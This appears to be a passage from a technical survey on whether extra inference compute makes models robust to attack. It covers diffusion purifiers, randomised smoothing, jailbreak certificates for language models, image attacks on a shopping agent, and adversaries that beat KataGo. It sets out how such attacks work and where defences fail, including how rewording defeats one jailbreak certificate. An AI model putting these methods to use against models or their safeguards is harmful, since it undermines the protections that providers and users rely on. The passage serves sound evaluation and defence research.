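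The defence that uses the most computation tries eleven strengths of cleaning, with five steps for each, and compares two altered copies of the picture at every step. Its designers had tested it with a one-step attack on the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues ran a 1,000-step attack on the full defence. They averaged the gradient over the intermediate pictures that the cleaning produced, so that the attack pushed every stage towards a wrong answer.

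The defence that used eight times the computation could not have worked, because it makes the classifier more confident in whichever answer it already ranks highest and so cannot correct a wrong one. The inflated confidence only interferes with attacks that rely on the classifier's scores. Under an attack that used only the final labels, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence.

### Diffusion purification

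Croce and colleagues did not test the purifiers that have since received the most attention, which use diffusion models. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known of these, DiffPure. It works in three steps:

1. Mix the picture with random noise, enough to drown the attacker's pattern.
2. Run a diffusion model, which estimates the noise in the picture and removes it little by little.
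3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

If $x$ is the attacked picture and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the first step produces

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\; x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. Diffusion models commonly turn a clean picture into pure noise over 1,000 steps. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses only the first 100, where $\alpha$ is about 0.9. The added noise then has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, while the attacker can change each value by at most 8. The diffusion model removes the noise in another 100 steps, each of which requires a full run of its network.

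Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes clean and attacked pictures harder to tell apart as groups, unless the two groups are already identical. But noise also destroys the picture's content. A second theorem gives an upper limit on how far the cleaned picture can end up from the original, and this limit rises with the amount of noise. The defender therefore wants enough noise to hide the attack, but not so much that the cleaned picture shows a different object, such as a deer instead of a horse.

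*ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off under a strong attack. Going from 100 noise steps to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0% and lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92.4% to 87.9%. With still more noise, robust accuracy eventually falls too. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), it peaked at about 200 steps.

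In DiffPure's first tests, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet-28-10 with no adversarial training. This was about 5 points more than the best adversarially trained network of that size without extra real data. DiffPure also seemed to work against many kinds of attack. On a smaller network, adversarial training against per-pixel changes gave 49% accuracy under that attack but only 5% under one that slightly warps the picture. Using DiffPure instead gave 70% and 55%. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that the method was too slow for real-time use.

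### The re-evaluations

To attack DiffPure with PGD, an attacker needs the gradient of the whole process, including 100 runs of the diffusion network. The usual backward pass stores the intermediate results of every run, which takes more memory than a graphics chip has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation to recover the gradient. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how accurately a computer solves that equation.

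Lee and Kim avoided the second equation by removing the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which made the process short enough for an ordinary backward pass. They used this shorter process only to create the attack, then tested the resulting pictures on the full defence. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD, with gradients averaged over random draws, was 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.8% when it used theirs.

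Li and colleagues went further and computed the gradient of the full process. They stored only some of the intermediate results and recomputed the others when needed, which saves memory but takes longer. Three studies thus give three figures for DiffPure in front of the same larger classifier, a WideResNet-70-16:

| Study | Gradient used in the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 71.3% |
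| Lee and Kim | Shortened cleaning process | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Full cleaning process | 45.8% |

Each study tested 512 pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. The first drop is far too large to be chance, while the second is less certain. Li and colleagues also doubled the number of attack steps and, separately, the number of random draws, but neither change lowered the accuracy further. The re-evaluations can also be checked against each other on the defence that uses 176 times the computation, where Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 33.7% and Lee and Kim independently got 33.5%.

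Other purifiers fell further. A version of DiffPure that steers the cleaned picture towards the input fell from 75.6% to 24.1% in Lee and Kim's tests. It scored 38.4% without steering, so steering weakened the defence. Steering preserves more of the picture and improves accuracy on clean inputs, but presumably preserves more of the attack too. DISCO, which predicts clean colours without a diffusion model, fell from 47.2% to zero.

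### More denoising steps

A provider with spare computing power could run the diffusion model for more steps. Li and colleagues tested this while holding the amount of noise constant. They used two standard ways of removing the noise, only one of which adds a little fresh noise at each step.

| Denoising steps | Fresh noise: clean accuracy | Fresh noise: robust accuracy | No fresh noise: clean accuracy | No fresh noise: robust accuracy |
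|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 45.8% | 93.5% | 41.2% |
| 10 | 84.8% | 41.0% | 92.2% | 41.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 31.3% | 92.4% | 42.2% |
| 1 | 17.6% | – | 91.8% | 41.4% |

When the cleaning adds no fresh noise, one step protects as well as a hundred. Extra steps do help when it adds fresh noise, because a small number of steps then ruins the picture. But even the best result in the table is only about 4 points more robust than a single step without fresh noise, and it takes a hundred times the computation.

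*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that purification's robustness comes mainly from randomness. Tests by Nie and colleagues seem to support this, since robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when the purifier added no fresh noise during denoising. Under the stronger attack of Li and colleagues, the difference at 100 steps was less than 5 points, so much of the apparent benefit of fresh noise came from the weakness of the first attack. Both versions of the method still add random noise at the start, so neither experiment shows how a purifier would do without randomness.

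### Why expensive defences tend to be overrated

Adding denoising steps greatly increases the computation needed to test a defence, even when the extra steps barely change the result. Li and colleagues used 200 attack steps with 20 random draws each, and every draw went through 100 denoising steps. That is 400,000 runs of the diffusion network for one picture, or about 200 million for a sample of 512. With five denoising steps, the same test takes a twentieth of the computation.

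Researchers who lack the computing power for this have to take shortcuts, most of which weaken the attack. One earlier test of DiffPure computed the full gradient but reported robust accuracy of 53.5%, which Li and colleagues attribute to too few attack steps or random draws. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so any error from a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. RobustBench has no standard figure for comparison because it excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while answering.

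Better software has reduced the memory needed to attack diffusion-based cleaning. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes the gradient one segment at a time and can attack a diffusion process of 1,000 steps with almost constant memory, while an earlier method could not handle 30 steps.

An attack that needs less computation ignores the cleaning step on the backward pass, the same shortcut that defeats rounding. It works well against simple filters but badly against diffusion models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring or JPEG compression returns nearly the same picture, while a diffusion purifier makes large changes even to a clean picture, so the shortcut gives the wrong gradient. DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy under this attack in its original evaluation, and many earlier purifiers had not been tested against anything stronger.

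### Purifying in front of a robust classifier

Adding purification to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination gave the benefits of both. One adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell from 69.0% to 58.2% when Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of it, and to 53.0% when they doubled the number of noise steps. A second network's fell from 55.3% to 54.0% and then to 51.5%.

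This agrees with the study by Croce and colleagues, in which four classifiers became weaker. A provider that already has a robust classifier would therefore pay more per query for a less robust system by adding purification. The argument for purification is stronger for a provider with an ordinary model that it cannot afford to retrain.

### What purifiers keep under strong attack

An ordinary classifier has no robustness of its own, so DiffPure's remaining 46% is a real gain. Some later purifiers have done better. Lee and Kim cleaned each picture eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and combined the answers from ten such runs. With the smaller WideResNet, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 55.8%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it reached 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison.

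With their settings, each CIFAR-10 answer takes ten runs of 470 denoising steps, or 4,700 steps in total. The ten runs add little robustness, since Lee and Kim found that combining more runs mainly improved accuracy on clean pictures. Their attack used a shortened version of the cleaning process and ran for only 20 steps on ImageNet, so the ImageNet figure in particular may be too high.

Li and colleagues put the extra computation into training instead. They built their purifier, ADBM, by taking a trained diffusion model and training it further on attacked pictures, so that it learns to remove the attack along with the noise. This extra training takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original model. They compared ADBM with DiffPure, using five denoising steps for both, and with a classifier adversarially trained against per-pixel changes. The attacks limited the change to each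 pixel, the sum of all changes, or their Euclidean size.

| Defence | Per-pixel limit | Limit on the sum | Euclidean limit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% | 36.1% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% | 49.1% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 53.5% |

Adversarial training does clearly better than purification against the attack used in training, but clearly worse against the other two. Purification is therefore more useful to a provider that does not know what kind of attack to expect. This advantage does not depend on heavy computation per query, since ADBM still averages 52.8% with a single denoising step.

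When attackers cannot see the weights, purifiers can do better than adversarially trained networks, even under the per-pixel limit used in adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of house-number photos, Li and colleagues tried three attacks that only send queries and one that reuses pictures made to fool the unprotected classifier. ADBM averaged 93.2% accuracy, almost the same as on clean pictures, and DiffPure averaged 92.2%, compared with 81.4% for the best adversarially trained network. These attacks are closer to what an outsider can do to a system on a provider's servers, but they also assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the purifier, and a real attacker might learn about it.

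A purifier can also fail completely against a different kind of change. The DiffBreak attack alters broad, smooth features of a picture and limits how different the picture looks to a viewer, instead of how much each pixel changes. A diffusion model has trouble removing such changes because they resemble natural variation. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. Its own purifier, which uses a diffusion model to help adjust the picture, was substantially more robust.

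### Realistic compression

Compressing a picture and restoring it also discards small details, but takes much less computation. Ordinary JPEG compression fails against adaptive attacks, but newer compression programs use neural networks to fill in the lost details. For example, if the exact texture of a tree's leaves is lost, such a program generates a plausible texture.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, found that this realism makes attacks harder. They passed images through CRDR, a program with adjustable realism, before an ordinary ImageNet classifier labelled them. At a budget of 4/255, the strongest of their adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to 16.3% with low realism and 34.5% with high realism. They suggest that realistic restorations stay close to the natural pictures the classifier was trained on, and that the invented details help to obscure the attack.

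They also looked for gradient masking. Another program, Hyperprior, kept 78.8% accuracy when they attacked it with its own gradients, but only 1.0% when they took the gradients from a second network trained to imitate it, so its apparent robustness came from masking. With realistic CRDR, using its own gradients gave one of the strongest attacks, as expected without masking, and accuracy fell almost to zero when the budget was large enough.

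The robustness is real but smaller than the main results suggest, because most of the tests ran for only ten attack steps. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, Räber and colleagues also tried longer attacks:

| Attack steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

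High realism keeps its lead throughout, but about half of the robustness at 4/255 and nearly three quarters at 8/255 disappears as the attack gets longer. CRDR also lowers accuracy on clean pictures to 62%, and it made every adversarially trained classifier tested with it less accurate under attack.

CRDR's main advantage over diffusion is speed. On one graphics card, Räber and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds to clean 100 pictures with CRDR and more than an hour with Lee and Kim's purifier. Including the classifier, inference took 4 times as long as normal with CRDR and over 7,200 times as long with Lee and Kim's purifier. At ten attack steps, CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 was 35.9%, compared with a published 42.2% for Lee and Kim's method. The extra computation therefore added only 6.3 percentage points, although we do not know how accurate the slower defence would be under 400 steps.

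### Purifiers for AI agents

By late 2026, researchers had begun to test purifiers on AI agents that read web pages as pictures. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an agent on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and asked it to choose a product from a shop page with five photographs. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent would pick it. The attacker's budget was 64/255, large enough to leave visible traces, and some of the changes were designed to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply.

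The table gives the share of attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly. The cost to clean accuracy is in percentage points.

| Defence | Cost to clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion purifier, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise over most of the page | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

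The diffusion purifier did far better than JPEG for the same loss of clean accuracy, but its true figures against an informed attacker are probably lower than reported. The adaptive attack took 60 steps with two random draws each, so it ran the defence about 120 times per attempt, compared with 4,000 times in the test of DiffPure by Li and colleagues. The test also used only 60 attacked pages. Lin and colleagues describe the adaptive results as upper bounds.

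Handling the page at full size was essential. Earlier purifiers shrink every picture to the diffusion model's input size of 256 by 256 pixels, which makes small text unreadable. On a test of reading text in photographs, shrinking lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points. Cleaning the photograph in overlapping tiles lowered it by only 4.0 points when the agent took a vote over 20 cleaned versions.

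Extra denoising steps again made little difference. The purifier's original 200-step version takes 45.6 seconds to clean a shop page once, while the four-step version takes about one second. When attackers did not know about the defence, the agent chose correctly on 88.3% of the pages with the 200-step version and 87.5% with the four-step version.

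## Can computing power buy a guarantee?

Several of the defences described so far looked strong until someone found a better attack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, write that this has happened to every defence without a proof, except those based on adversarial training. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer. Within that limit, the proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, however much computing power the attacker has. The main certified method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which runs the network many times for each input.

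### How randomised smoothing works

The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. The noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Others had proposed this method earlier, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest guarantee it can give. The answer stays the same as long as the Euclidean size of the attacker's change is less than

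$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

$R$ is the certified radius. $p_A$ is the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the classifier answers "panda" on 90% of the noisy copies and "gibbon" on the other 10%. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. An attacker limited to a radius of 1 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

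The proof depends on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original picture and those of the attacked one. The noise scatters the copies in every direction, including the one in which the attacker moved the picture, so both sets come from largely the same range of pictures, in slightly different proportions. The classifier's votes therefore cannot differ much between the two sets.

To find the most that an attacker could gain, Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible classifier that still answers "panda" on 90% of the original's copies. Its "gibbon" answers all lie in the direction in which the attacker moves the picture. A change of size 0.5 lowers its share of "panda" answers from 90% to 61%, still a majority. The share falls to 50% only at a change of 0.64, which is the certified radius. No real classifier with the same votes can do worse. The proof assumes nothing else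 about the classifier, so the method works with a network of any size.

### What extra copies buy

A provider cannot know $p_A$ exactly and has to estimate it from a limited number of copies. Even if all $n$ copies get the same answer, the true $p_A$ may be below 100%, because a few rare mistakes might not have come up. At 99.9% confidence, the lowest plausible $p_A$ is the one that would produce $n$ agreeing copies only 0.1% of the time, so $p_A^n = 0.001$. This limits the radius to

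$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big)$$

| Copies, all agreeing | Lowest plausible $p_A$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.8σ |

A thousand times as much computation multiplies the radius by only about two and a half, and that is the best case, in which all the copies agree. When some copies disagree, extra copies only make the estimate of $p_A$ more exact.

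Answering a query takes far fewer copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify a picture with 100,000 copies, but 0.15 seconds to answer with 100 copies. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier whether or not the provider calculates a radius for each query. A provider could therefore certify a sample of test pictures in advance and answer each user's query with 100 copies. Each answer would still take about 100 times the ordinary computation.

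With few copies, the vote is sometimes too close to call and the system declines to answer. This happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can push the vote towards a tie, so that the system often gives no answer even if the change to the picture is within the certified radius.

### Removing the noise before classification

Doubling σ doubles the largest possible radius and takes no extra computation, but more noise also hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy pictures to reduce this problem. Their best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was 49%, meaning that the system labelled 49% of test pictures correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

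Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71.1% using two existing networks with no further training. A diffusion model with 552 million weights cleans each noisy copy in one step, and a classifier with 305 million weights labels the result. The guarantee still holds because the proof can treat the two networks as one classifier. Unlike the diffusion purifiers in the previous section, which had no guarantee, this system adds known noise many times and counts how often each label comes up.

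Their ImageNet results, with 10,000 copies per picture, show how much accuracy the noise costs:

| Noise level σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros follow from the limit of 3.2σ for 10,000 copies, which is 0.8 when σ is 0.25. The classifier alone labels 88.6% of clean pictures correctly, so even the lowest noise level lowers that figure by about 6 percentage points.

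Certification is slow. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each picture and processed 825 copies a second on an A100 chip, so one certificate takes about two minutes and the full test set takes about 14 days for each noise level. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. A certificate using 10,000 copies would take about 8 minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about 4 hours if it is the time for each copy.

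Standard multi-step denoising made the results worse, because the diffusion model added details that could belong to another class. A different procedure, which adds no fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times, helped. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on the cleaned pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%. But with a stronger classifier, accuracy was 50.8% after one step and 54.0% with the 35-run procedure. A better classifier therefore gave most of the gain with far less computation per copy.

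### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent ImageNet figures. It keeps the diffusion denoiser but trains the classifier on the cleaned pictures most likely to mislead it. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already reached 53.0% at a radius of 1.5.

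| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71% | 54% | 38% | 30% | 13% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | – | – | 53% | – | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so their figures have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Still, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 has clearly risen since 2019, while the number of copies per picture fell from 100,000 to 10,000. Better networks produced this gain, though each copy now takes more computation.

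Extra training can also replace much of the computation per query. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to represent noisy and clean versions of a picture alike, so it can label a noisy copy without a separate denoiser. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues' method, with 85 times less inference compute. The paper also reports that an earlier method that uses many denoising steps and a vote took 52 minutes per picture. The new network's accuracy was still rising as its size and the training batches increased. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each picture, which makes certification almost ten times faster.

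Another approach is to choose the noise level separately for each picture. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) used one smoothed network to pick the level and another to classify, which took about 60% more time per certificate. On ImageNet, this system certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 33.6% of pictures at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, beating the previous method of the same kind. In the paper's own tests, a fixed noise level of 0.5 did 1 to 4 percentage points better at all three radii, but it certified nothing at a radius of 2, where the dual system certified 17.0%.

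### Guarantees without sampling

A network can also have a guarantee built into its design. If its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, a change of size $r$ in the input cannot change the output by more than $r$. Suppose such a network has two classes and gives a positive number for one and a negative number for the other. If the output is 0.8, no input change smaller than 0.8 can alter the answer. Computing this guarantee takes a single run of the network, and it is certain instead of 99.9% likely.

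But such networks have been small and inaccurate. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach up to 2 billion weights, using layers that rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 14.2% for the best earlier network of this kind to 22.4%. This is far below the 64% that smoothing has reached, but the network does not need the 10,000 copies that smoothing uses. It also labels only 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly.

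Larger networks did better when there was enough data. On 400 ImageNet classes, using 16 times as many weights raised the share of certified pictures from 22.9% to 30.0%. But on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, quadrupling the number of weights lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, and they overcame it by adding generated pictures, as is also done in adversarial training.

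### Changes outside the radius

These radii are small compared with the changes made by the attacks in earlier sections. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change with a Euclidean size of 1.74. Sun and colleagues' system certified only 8.8% of pictures at a radius of 1.75, while the best network on RobustBench keeps 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, though without a proof. This comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because the certified radius also covers larger changes to a few pixels. On ImageNet, a change of 4/255 to every value has a size of about 6, twice the largest radius in the tables above. A sticker of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each value by half the full range has a size of about 43.

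Even within the radius, most of the changes the guarantee covers would never occur naturally. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) therefore shapes the noise to follow the differences between similar real pictures. In a smile-recognition test, raising σ from 0.02 to 0.5 reduced the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing from 93% to 45%, while the new method stayed at 92%. But the two guarantees cover different changes. The new one covers natural variation, which an attacker's change need not resemble.

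### Attempts to certify language models

Text has no natural equivalent of the Euclidean radius, so certificates for language models usually count changed characters or tokens. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first formal certificate against jailbreaks was SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the jailbreak fails as

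$$P = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, s^t (1-s)^{N-t}$$

where $N$ is the number of copies and $s$ is the chance that a single scrambled copy does not jailbreak the model. If $s$ is 70%, the defence succeeds 92% of the time with 11 copies and almost always with 101. If $s$ is 40%, it succeeds 25% of the time with 11 copies and only about 2% with 101. Extra computation therefore helps only if scrambling already defeats the attack more than half the time.

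To calculate $s$, the certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* reports that this rarely holds. In tests with GCG and PAIR, another automated attack, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper instead assumes that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from such tests. That is more realistic, but a guarantee based on known attacks may not hold for a new one. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a vote over scrambled copies gave little protection against an attacker that knew about it.

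*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes random parts of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama-3, this reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for a defence that scrambles characters. The guarantee covers only attacks that change a limited number of tokens, and the 1.2% is a measured result rather than a guaranteed one.

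That number is small unless the defence deletes most of the prompt. Suppose an attacker can change any of 100 tokens and each copy keeps 20 of them. If the attacker changes three tokens, 51% of the copies contain none of the changes, so a majority can still be safe. With four changed tokens, only 40% of the copies are unaffected and the guarantee is lost. To cover 12 changed tokens, each copy could keep only 5 of the 100, so the model would see very little of the prompt. A user who rewords a harmful request can easily change more than 12 tokens.

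## Does searching further ahead protect a game-playing system?

A game-playing program can spend more inference compute on a move by examining more of the positions that might follow. The board game Go is a good test of whether this protects against attack, because the best programs beat the best human players and one setting controls how far they search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that an attacker can only make legal moves, and that a Go program has no basic conflict between playing well and resisting attack. Most of the research concerns KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program.

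### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network learned from games that the program played against itself. For any board position, it gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead:

1. Start from the current position and follow promising moves until they lead to a position that the search has not yet examined.
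2. Run the network on the new position to estimate the chance of winning from there.
3. Add this estimate to the running average of every move that led there.
4. Repeat for a set number of visits, then usually play the move that the search examined most.

With one visit, KataGo relies on the network alone. In the first step, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_c}$$

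Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate after move $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the network's probability for that move, and $\alpha$ is a constant. $N$ is the number of positions examined so far from this point, and $n_c$ is how many of them came after $c$. The second term is a bonus for rarely examined moves, but it also depends on the network. If the network gives a strong move a hundredth of the probability it should have, the search must examine 10,000 times as many positions before that move, still unexamined, gets the same bonus.

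Search makes KataGo far stronger in ordinary play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional and that KataGo surpasses every human with more than 128 visits. They estimate that its rating at 512 visits is more than 600 points above the top human player's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

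### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. It used that network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. The adversary started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before later ones.

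The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, although it was trained with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

Training a new adversary against the patched program exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would, but its network rates the ring as safe. The network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for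 most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

A comment in *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, suggests that the network counts the same empty points two or three times as it goes round the ring. Large rings are rare in the games that KataGo plays against itself, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a correct but more complex method.

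This adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics chip running for a day). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the estimate to 10%. A version from about halfway through training already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

### What more visits achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the ring attack at several search settings. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout:

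| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Search clearly helped, but much less than in ordinary play. Based on Wang and colleagues' figures for one KataGo network, a tenfold increase in visits adds about 490 rating points, enough to win 94% of games against the same network with the original number of visits. Against the adversary, the gain calculated from the table is only about 135 points per tenfold increase, though with so few games it could be between 100 and 170.

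Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. If KataGo's rating against the adversary kept rising at the same rate, it would need about 16 times as many visits, or about 16 hours per move, to win half its games. If the adversary's win rate fell in a straight line instead, KataGo would need almost 900 times as many, or about five weeks per move. A data centre could reduce this time by examining many positions at once, as the researchers did with 1,024 parallel threads, but this tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

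Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a valid way to improve robustness but "not a practical defense" against this attack. The results may overstate how well search protects KataGo, because the adversary never trained against a version using more than 131,072 visits and predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. Training against a deeper search might produce a stronger attack, though each training game would take more computation. Searching more did not help the adversary, whose win rate was highest when it used 128 to 600 visits.

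An earlier attack on a copy of AlphaZero, the program whose design KataGo follows, showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new adversaries against each. In the table, an adversary's training compute includes the compute spent on any earlier adversary it started from. The last three columns give the adversary's win rate at different numbers of KataGo visits.

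| Defended system | Its training, GPU-days | New adversary's training, GPU-days | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 (13%) | – | 65% | 27% |
| The same network, different attack | 33,482 | 1,865 (6%) | 91% | – | – |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 (9%) | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 28,296 | 7,337 (26%) | – | 59% | 42% |
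| The same network, separate adversary | 28,296 | 1,401 (5%) | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2,632 (467%) | – | – | 78% |

In December 2022, KataGo's official training run began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

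Tseng and colleagues repeated this against two later networks. The attack on the May 2024 network started from the 2023 adversary and took 293 further GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used for KataGo. An attacker who has one working attack may therefore need very little compute to adapt it to an updated system.

They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network, which the "gift" attack exploits. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective with more search. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer explains that the network misses something only two or three moves ahead, which search can correct fairly easily. Fights around rings are harder, and they come in a vast number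 of variations that look similar to humans but that the network handles differently.

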